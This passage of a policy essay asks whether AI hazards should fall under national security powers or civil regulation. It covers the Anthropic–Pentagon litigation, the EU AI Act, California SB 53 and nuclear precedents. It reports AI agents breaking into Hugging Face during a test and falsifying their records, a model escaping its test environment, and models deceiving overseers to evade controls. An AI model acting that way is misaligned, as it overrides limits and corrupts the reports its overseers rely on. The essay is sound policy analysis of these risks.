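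The government's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivering it. At a hearing in March, government lawyer Eric Hamilton described the fear that the company would "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). In July, the Justice Department added that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports.

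The argument about opacity has some merit, because developers do not fully understand why their models behave as they do, and a test can miss behavior that appears only in unusual conditions. But it applies equally to every other company that sells the Pentagon a large AI model. To single out Anthropic, the government had to show that the company was less trustworthy than the other suppliers. Lin found that the government's reasons for distrust were mainly things the company had said in public.

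She held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under section 3252, that the government had punished it for protected speech, and that the company should have had a hearing first. She also found no sign that officials had considered less intrusive measures. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics, and permanently blocked the designation.

The government's conduct weakened its case. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential only days before he declared it a danger. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA reportedly began using it. Lin thought nobody who really feared sabotage would behave this way. Her inference is persuasive for the people at the top, but large governments often do contradictory things, and the officials who wanted Mythos may not have shared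 Hegseth's fears.

### The ruling of 25 September

The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon four weeks later. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorized and necessary. He had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but he wrote that the definition in the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

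The majority based this conclusion on the verb "manipulate," which does not require an intent to harm, as when a doctor manipulates a joint. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so in the majority's view it manipulates the design of its product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, a summary by lawyers for government contractors, explains that the judges contrasted this verb with "adversary" in section 3252, which more clearly implies hostility. They therefore did not dispute Lin's conclusion under that statute.

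Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a general term at the end of a list should take its meaning from the words before it. "Otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so in her view it should mean something deceptive or subversive. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her as writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

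Henderson's reading fits the law's purpose better, since Endrias and Rozenshtein found that Congress had been thinking of companies open to control by foreign adversaries, such as Huawei and the Russian software company Kaspersky. The majority's reading fits the words "any person" better, and judges usually prefer what Congress enacted to what its members had in mind. But the lawyers at National Law Review warn that under that reading, officials could now designate a software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or because it sends out updates.

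### The same facts, read twice

The two courts also disagreed about whether Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon had motivated the actions against the company. The Pentagon had kept negotiating after the criticism. The D.C. Circuit treated this as evidence that the speech hadn't bothered the department, which cut ties only when the company rejected its terms. Lin thought it showed that officials were willing to make a private deal after publicly punishing the company. In her court, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, and it could not.

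They also differed over less intrusive measures, an obvious one being to let the contract end and buy from another supplier. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It also doubted that the designation hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination for the same reasons would have, and mentioned reports that the company's value had since risen above $900 billion. That figure suggests the company survived the designation, but it is little help in judging whether officials needed to use it.

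The two courts differed partly in how far they deferred to the government. Lin said the government was owed deference on national security and left the choice of supplier to the Pentagon, but she checked whether its reasons matched the evidence. The D.C. Circuit also deferred to the reasons, asking mainly whether the fear was reasonable. A court that does this will uphold some well-founded fears that officials cannot prove, along with some pretexts. It has few ways to tell them apart when the product is too complicated for anyone to inspect.

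National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that one designation is permanently blocked but the other remains in force, so contractors must still keep Claude out of covered Pentagon work. The rest of the government may use it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November.

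Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted in early March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about section 3252, the statute they expected the Pentagon to rely on, but wrong about the 2018 law. Rozenshtein, a law professor, later filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

### Which of the four cases the powers reach

The table applies each power to the four cases.

| Power | Finding required | Pathogen | Unauthorized agent | Loss of control | Gradual displacement |
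|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US investment review | Foreign person with intent and capability | Only through a foreign purchase | Only through a foreign purchase | Only through a foreign purchase | No |
| UK Act of 2021 | Risk to national security from an acquisition | Only through an acquisition | Only through an acquisition | Only through an acquisition | Hardly |
| Section 1758 | Technology essential to national security | Foreign users only | Exports only | Exports only | No |
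| Emergency economic powers | Extraordinary threat largely from abroad | If the group is largely foreign | If the agent comes from abroad | If the system comes from abroad | No |
| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | No | No | No | No |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Any person who may manipulate a product | No | Perhaps, in products the government buys | Perhaps, in products the government buys | No |

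These powers fit the pathogen case surprisingly poorly, even though it easily met the definitions of security. The attackers have both intent and capability, but the powers control investments, exports and purchases, and a small domestic group may need none of those. Police and prosecutors would have to deal with such an attack under criminal law.

Section 4713, enacted in 2018, comes closest to covering an AI hazard, but only because the D.C. Circuit majority read it as not requiring a bad motive. If a developer accidentally trained an agent to take shortcuts through other people's computers and sold it to the Pentagon, officials could use section 3252 only by calling the developer an adversary, which would be absurd. Under the majority's reading of section 4713, they could argue that the training had changed how the product works, whatever the developer intended.

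Officials might still lose. Anthropic chose its restrictions and told the Pentagon about them, but a careless developer doesn't choose its agent's bad behavior, and it is hard to argue that someone can manipulate a product by accident. Even if officials won, they could only remove the agent from government contracts. They could not make the developer fix the agent or stop running it on the company's own computers, which is where OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

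## Whether AI hazards belong in security frameworks or in separate regimes

An American company that loses track of its own AI agents is unlikely to face action from the committee on foreign investment or under the export rules, though ordinary regulators may be more likely to act. The European Union and some American states have passed laws on the most capable AI models that apply regardless of the developer's intent or ownership. Because these civil regimes don't require a finding of a threat to national security, they can deal with domestic accidents, which most security powers can't. However, the regulators who run them have no intelligence agents and usually have little money.

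### How European law defines the danger

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes this as a risk that comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from how widely people use the models, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model.

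This definition requires neither intent nor a particular event, and all four test cases could meet it. If the argument for gradual displacement is right, such displacement is a foreseeable harm to society as a whole.

Officials need a quicker way to decide which models to look at. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they do 4 × 10^18 a second, and would reach the threshold in about a month:

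10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The threshold is based on how much computing a developer used, which is fairly easy to check but only a rough guide to how dangerous the model is. A small model trained on the right data might help somebody make a pathogen more than a much larger model built to write advertisements. The European Commission's *Article 51* partly addresses this. The Commission can classify a smaller model as equally capable, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it must revise the threshold when technical progress requires it.

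Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the code requires developers to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They estimate how likely and how severe each risk is and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they take precautions and assess it again. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that developers must also consider a wider list, including risks to societal well-being and democratic processes.

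The short list explicitly includes the pathogen and loss-of-control cases, and an unauthorized agent would fall under cyber offence or loss of control. Gradual displacement is covered only if it falls under the wider list. Even then, a developer could easily conclude that it has nothing to report, because each company assesses its own model and no single model takes away people's influence over their government. If ten companies each contribute a tenth of the problem, all ten may honestly judge their share acceptable.

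The Act also exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. According to the European Commission, it exempts research, development and prototyping before a model's release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a European developer that had the same accident with an unreleased model could at least argue that the Act did not cover it.

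### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

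No U.S. statute on foreign investment, exports or suppliers contains anything like that last item. The law covers the pathogen case and loss of control directly, and covers an unauthorized agent if the damage is large enough.

Fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage is a low threshold for "catastrophic" harm. Either would score only 3 out of 5 for impact on the British register's 2025 scale, and the experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues used "catastrophic" for a million deaths. But a low threshold makes sense in a law that mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report what goes wrong, because those duties cost little compared with a billion-dollar accident.

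The "single incident" requirement is a bigger limitation. If an agent stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated break-ins over a year, the thefts would total $2 billion, but none would come near the threshold. Gradual displacement is even further from qualifying, because it involves no incident at all and people's lost influence is not property.

Developers must report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Loss of control counts as a serious incident only if it kills or injures somebody, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. An incident like the one at Hugging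 Face might qualify, because OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack and some of them falsified their records.

New York's RAISE Act originally set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments in 2026 brought its definition close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois lawmakers have also taken up the subject in SB 315.

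### Who has the intelligence, the speed and the powers?

People who want security agencies in charge argue that nobody else can do the job. The most ambitious version of this argument is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They write that the best way to deal with AI is to view it "through a national security lens", and they count uncontrolled AI systems as a threat alongside rival states and terrorists.

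Hendrycks and colleagues' central idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is modelled on nuclear deterrence. A country racing to build a system far more intelligent than any human would endanger everybody if it lost control of the system, and could dominate everybody if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project beforehand, by hacking the data centre or, in an extreme case, bombing it. Each government knows that the others think this way, so each should hesitate to race. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep it stable, they want governments to make their warnings clear, let others see into their data centres and build those centres far from cities.

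Spying on a rival's data centre and threatening to sabotage it are plainly jobs for security services. But this kind of deterrence comes only from outside, so an American developer that took foolish risks with its own system would mainly have to fear Chinese saboteurs. That makes deterrence poorly suited to regulating domestic companies. Hendrycks and colleagues also want AI companies to detect malicious users, and they call for legal limits on what AI agents may do and measures against the disruption from rapid automation. Courts and a labour ministry could handle much of this.

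Speed is a better argument for giving AI hazards to the security agencies. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose newest model makes AI research ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model is close to being able to deceive its overseers and may soon be able to hack its way out. The company keeps using it because a less careful competitor might otherwise take the lead. A few employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell. National security officials have heard of the danger but treat China as a higher priority.

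An agency that must collect public comments for three months before it acts would be of little use in such an emergency. Wasil and colleagues recommend an emergency unit, regular drills, and a hotline staffed by people who can recognize an AI emergency. They also want the government to interview developers' employees and station permanent inspectors inside the companies. But they borrowed the idea of resident inspectors from nuclear safety, which a civilian regulator oversees in the United States.

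*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, surveyed 111 American security practitioners, 87% of whom worked or had worked in government. Asked for the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In written answers, respondents complained that the government could not test AI systems independently and had to rely on what companies told it. They also saw no mechanism for acting on a sign that people were losing control of an AI system.

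The institute found respondents through professional contacts, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey, so respondents may worry about AI more than their colleagues do. But they have less reason to exaggerate the failings of the agencies they worked for.

Security agencies can find out what foreigners and criminals are planning and stop them by force, which a regulator can't easily copy. That ability is essential in the pathogen case. In the unauthorized agent case, officials mostly need to gain access to a company, read its logs and make it change what it does, and a legislature could give those powers to either a security agency or a regulator.

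### An incident regime built from civil parts

In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes a legal duty with three phases.

In the preparatory phase, before a developer releases a frontier system to the public, it writes a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The claim that a model is not a serious cyber threat might rest on a narrower claim, for example that the model can't help a technical user who is not a security expert find and exploit a weakness under realistic conditions. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in the case. Suppose a student with no security training uses the model to break into a practice network. Nobody has lost anything, and California would not count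 this as an incident, but the developer has one to report because its claim now looks doubtful.

The rapid response phase begins when the developer discovers the incident. The developer must tell a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at the latest. If necessary, the agency coordinates an emergency effort to contain the harm.

In the last phase, which Ortega calls "hardening defences", the agency investigates the cause. It can test the system extensively, read the relevant documents and get some access to the model's inner workings. It can then require all relevant developers, including those that had no incident, to improve their procedures.

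Ortega's definition of an incident is clever because it catches near misses, but it also gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, since a vague case is hard to weaken. The agency would probably have to say which claims every case must contain, and Ortega leaves open which threats a case should cover. His scheme starts only after public release. He notes that developers could in principle write such cases for systems they use internally, an extension that looks more important after Hugging Face than it did in 2025.

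Ortega's proposal is about national security in name and purpose, but it takes its procedures from the civil agencies that regulate reactors, investigate plane crashes, write flight rules and oversee genetic engineering. He argues that AI belongs with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research because the worst accidents in each could kill thousands of people quickly. A civil regulator could presumably run his scheme too, though the security label might help it pass Congress.

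### Secrecy and safety research

Researchers need details to learn from an accident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues point out that developers' and testers' reports on the incidents of summer 2026 varied widely in detail and rigour. They also want to know what the instructions in those tests said, because without them outsiders can't tell whether a model misbehaved or followed badly written instructions. Classifying the reports would leave that question open and reduce the number of people able to ask it.

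Publishing everything would also be a mistake. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international safety report, says that sharing general methods for evaluating risks and building safeguards lowers the danger for everyone, while sharing work that makes models more capable raises it. Some research improves both safeguards and capabilities, because a safeguard that predicts harm well needs a model that is good at predicting.

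The risk of theft is another reason for secrecy. In *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Mahmood (2026) warns that no major AI company could stop a sophisticated state from stealing its best model. A thief could then easily remove the safeguards. This is a good reason to guard the model itself and the details of any unrepaired weakness, but it gives developers little reason to hide how an accident happened once they have fixed the cause.

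### How safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue that talk of national security has already made AI less safe. They base their argument on the ideas of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr separated estimating a risk from choosing the threshold above which somebody has to act. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should estimate the risk, and the threshold should reflect what the public values. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the level of risk that people accept in daily life.

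Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety groups now estimate AI's risks and also decide how much risk is acceptable. They accuse both of using a supposed arms race with China and speculation about human extinction to rush AI into weapons and infrastructure, under weaker standards than engineers apply to other dangerous systems. Adversaries could exploit the resulting failures, which would undermine the security that faster adoption was supposed to provide.

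The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 provides some evidence for this. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili and colleagues). The Pentagon, rather than a legislature, thereby set a threshold of sorts.

The accusation is less fair to people who warn of extinction and want stricter rules because of it, as Bengio does. Nor is it easy to apply Starr's limit to very large disasters. Suppose there is a 1% chance over 25 years that AI causes a catastrophe that kills 10 million of the world's 8 billion people:

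expected deaths: 0.01 × 10,000,000 = 100,000, or 4,000 a year

yearly risk per person: 4,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 2 million

This is 1/200 of Starr's limit of 1 in 10,000, so a regulator who looked only at individual risk would accept it. Most people would want to know more before accepting a 1% chance of ten million deaths. Starr's answer was to also consider "societal risk", the chance of a single event causing many deaths. Khlaaf and Myers West associate heavy reliance on societal risk with autocracies and armies, but they agree that democracies use both measures, and democracies would need both for AI.

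Security practitioners also disagree on a threshold. In the institute's survey, 35% would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe for the benefits of leading in AI, 26% would accept 5% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to give a figure. Of the 56 people who gave both an estimate and a limit, 61% put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at or above their own limit. This disagreement would make it hard to defend letting a few officials set the threshold in secret.

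But a civil regime isn't necessarily better. The European code of practice lets the developer decide whether a risk is acceptable, so Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint applies to the code too.

### Does a longer list mean weaker priorities?

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in the 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay *How Everything Became National Security* that American officials keep adding issues to the national security agenda and rarely remove any. Each addition may be reasonable, but an adviser with forty priorities can't give any of them much time. Loss of control over AI would be one more priority, and the official who studies it may have been moved from other security work, such as studying Russian submarines.

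One option is to bring only some AI hazards into security frameworks. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024) recommends that officials distinguish catastrophic from existential AI risks, and describes the catastrophic ones as more relevant to security professionals in the near term. It grades crises by how well governments can respond. Local governments can handle emergencies, and regional governments can handle disasters. A catastrophe requires the highest level of state response and is unmanageable at first, with great loss of life or economic damage. An existential risk would overwhelm every state and end in human extinction or the permanent collapse of civilization. CNAS considers catastrophes less speculative than existential risks, and many resemble threats that already concern officials, such as biological attacks and nuclear escalation.

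Adding only catastrophic risks would keep the list short. It would also allow for hazards that involve no enemy, since CNAS counts financial meltdowns caused by AI trading and accidental weapons launches as catastrophic risks. But the rule would be awkward to apply to loss of control. If a developer might still regain control, the loss is a potential catastrophe and belongs on the list, but if it is permanent and threatens everyone, it is an existential risk and comes off the list, even though officials would want the same tests and precautions beforehand in both cases.

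The practitioners in the institute's survey seem to make a similar distinction. Their median estimate was a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but only 26% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2050. Most of them were probably thinking of a failure that people can recover from, like the unauthorized agent. They answered before 15 July 2026, so OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in, published on 21 July, can't have influenced them.

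Drezner's objection also supports giving some AI hazards to bodies outside the security agencies. A civil regulator can test models for dangerous behaviour without taking time away from the officials who track submarines. The objection would be much stronger against a plan to send every AI problem to the National Security Council.

### Rivals abroad and developers at home

Security officials tend to look abroad for the source of a danger. In June 2024, CNAS thought AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China because the government there pushes development, handles crises badly and censors news of accidents. The best-documented accidents since then have been American, though this may partly reflect the censorship CNAS described. In August 2026, WIRED reported that a Chinese model, Kimi K3, had also escaped its test environment.

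Mahmood's proposals are an example of how the habit can affect a plan. He wants the government to keep America in the lead and reject "safetyism", his term for earlier approaches that he thinks would have overregulated AI. He acknowledges that "large-scale malfunction" becomes more likely as companies give AI agents more important work, and he wants agencies to test the most capable systems independently. But his list of emergency plans covers cyberattacks and biological weapons and omits malfunctions. He also wants tools to "track, assess, and potentially disable" dangerous foreign projects, but suggests nothing similar for domestic ones.

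Bengio replies that an AI system could escape control anywhere, and that a race to get ahead of adversaries makes this more likely because those racing take less care. He lists hostile use of AI among the main threats, along with damage to democracy, the concentration of power and loss of control, and argues that a remedy for one must not worsen the others. The Trump administration, which sees slowing down as itself the danger, mostly considers hostile use.

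Security agencies don't have to focus on rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues use security language throughout and still treat loss of control as a threat to every state, including the one that causes it. But an agency whose budget depends on foreign threats has little reason to look for domestic ones.

### Abuse of the label

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that American officials can use a security power against a domestic critic. Europeans worry about a different abuse, in which a government calls something national security to escape an ordinary law. In negotiating the AI Act, member states obtained a national security exclusion that applies whether a public body or a private company does the work. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) argues that this contradicts a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court that such an exception covers only purely governmental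 activity. Civil rights groups fear that governments will use the exclusion for purposes such as border control.

The court also tried to distinguish national security from public security, which EU law does regulate. Threats to national security are more serious and specific, while public security also covers the general and permanent risk of disturbances. A standing danger of AI accidents would probably fall under public security by that test. Verfassungsblog points out that nobody can apply the test when a company puts a product on the market, since the same system might later serve both purposes. A company that sells to both intelligence agencies and the police would have to make the police version comply with the Act, and the cost of building two versions may discourage abuse more effectively than the wording of the law.

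An ordinary regulator can also harass a company that a minister dislikes, but it usually has to publish its reasons, and a judge can normally see all the evidence behind them.

The European exclusion also creates a safety problem. California's definition similarly leaves out harm from lawful federal government activity. If an army loses control of an AI system it built for war, neither civil regime applies, even though the system may be the most dangerous one in the country, so armies would need their own independent safety inspectors.

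### Talking to other governments

Treating AI as a security threat can persuade presidents to negotiate, but it can also make them unwilling to reveal anything during the talks. Bengio wants treaties on the most advanced AI but warns that nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether a country is complying. He hopes that engineers can build such checks into AI chips. Mahmood, who shares few of Bengio's other views, also wants technical verification, so that foreign adversaries have to prove they are not using AI to threaten American lives.

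Many practitioners want international agreements on AI but doubt they would work. In the survey, 61% said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on weapons that use AI, and only 10% said it shouldn't. But they rated international coordination lowest among ways to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Accidents may be easier to negotiate about than weapons. The Soviet reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents whose radiation could cross a border. The Soviet Union and the United States signed it that day, though each had thousands of warheads aimed at the other. The convention left the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary. Washington and Beijing could try a similar agreement for AI agents that escape onto the internet, without first agreeing about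 military AI.

### Nuclear safety and nuclear security

Governments have treated safety and security as separate categories in nuclear power for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses "nuclear safety" for preventing accidents, such as those caused by a cracked pipe, and limiting their effects. It uses "nuclear security" for preventing, detecting and responding to theft, sabotage and other malicious acts, such as an intruder using a stolen pass.

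One regulator can cover both accidents and some attacks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes plant owners prevent accidents and employ guards who can fight off a small group of attackers. But under a rule from 1967, owners need not protect a plant against an attack by an enemy of the United States. A Florida resident challenged the rule because a power company was planning reactors at Turkey Point, not far from Cuba. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 1968, reasoning that defending Florida against Cuba was the military's job.

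An AI developer could have similar duties. It would have to keep out ordinary criminals and contain its own AI agents. The government would help defend it against foreign intelligence services, which Mahmood says no company can keep out.

Safety and security can conflict. Having few doors and keeping them locked helps guards control access, but it can trap workers in a fire. Since 2009 the commission has required plant owners to check whether a change that helps one will harm the other. AI developers have the same difficulty. For example, restrictions meant to stop hackers kept Hugging Face's staff from analysing an attack. The commission also publishes its safety findings but withholds details of security weaknesses, and Bengio's distinction suggests roughly the same division for AI.

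Until 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics complained that it was too lenient with an industry it wanted to expand, and Congress split it up. An agency told to keep America ahead of China would have the same conflict of interest if it also had to decide whether an American developer should stop training a model.

The nuclear precedent fits AI imperfectly. Models are harder to track than fuel rods because anyone who has a copy can make another. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent might also try to get around its safeguards, much as a dishonest employee would. Nuclear plants guard against dishonest employees under their security rules, by checking people's backgrounds and limiting what anyone can reach alone. A civil AI regulator would also need staff who plan for deliberate evasion, even if it dealt only with accidents.

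### The four cases under a divided model

| Case | Civil regulator | Security agencies | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Tests models before release and checks safeguards | Find and stop the group | Open models that anyone can copy |
| Unauthorized agent | Investigates the developer and orders changes | Help contain the break-in and look for a hostile state | Agents run by armies or by foreign developers |
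| Loss of control | Sets tests and limits beforehand | Cut off computers and power in an emergency | Anything after control is permanently lost |
| Gradual displacement | Considers a few effects of individual models | Little or nothing | Most of the problem |

In the pathogen case, the work divides fairly cleanly between the regulator and the police. The regulator's engineers can test whether a model would help attackers without knowing who they are, and police can find a laboratory without understanding the model. This arrangement is weakest for open models. Mahmood says they catch up with the best closed models in three months on average, and neither the developer nor the government can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

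The unauthorized agent case needs a rule for when security agencies hand over to the regulator, because at first nobody knows whether an intruder is a person or a program. Both could receive every serious report. Security agencies would lead as long as a hostile person might be involved, and the regulator would take over once investigators found that a developer's own system had acted by itself. Without such a rule, each body could assume the other was handling the incident, or the security agencies could keep the case and classify the lessons.

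Managing loss of control involves both prevention and emergency response. Testing models and barring companies from using the worst ones is the kind of preventive work regulators do in other industries. If a model begins to escape anyway, somebody has to cut off data centres within hours, perhaps in several countries, and a regulator can't do that alone. Regulators and security agencies would have to practise together, as Wasil and colleagues recommend.

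The divided model does almost nothing about gradual displacement. A nuclear regulator decides whether a reactor is safe, while governments and voters decide how much of a country's electricity should come from reactors. How much of the economy and the state people should hand over to AI is also a question for governments and voters. In the institute's survey, 39% of practitioners put humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats to national security, as many as chose cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems. About a sixth of those with government experience had worked in Congress, probably the only one of their workplaces that could do much about displacement. Congress would have to act while its members still depend on people's votes and wages.
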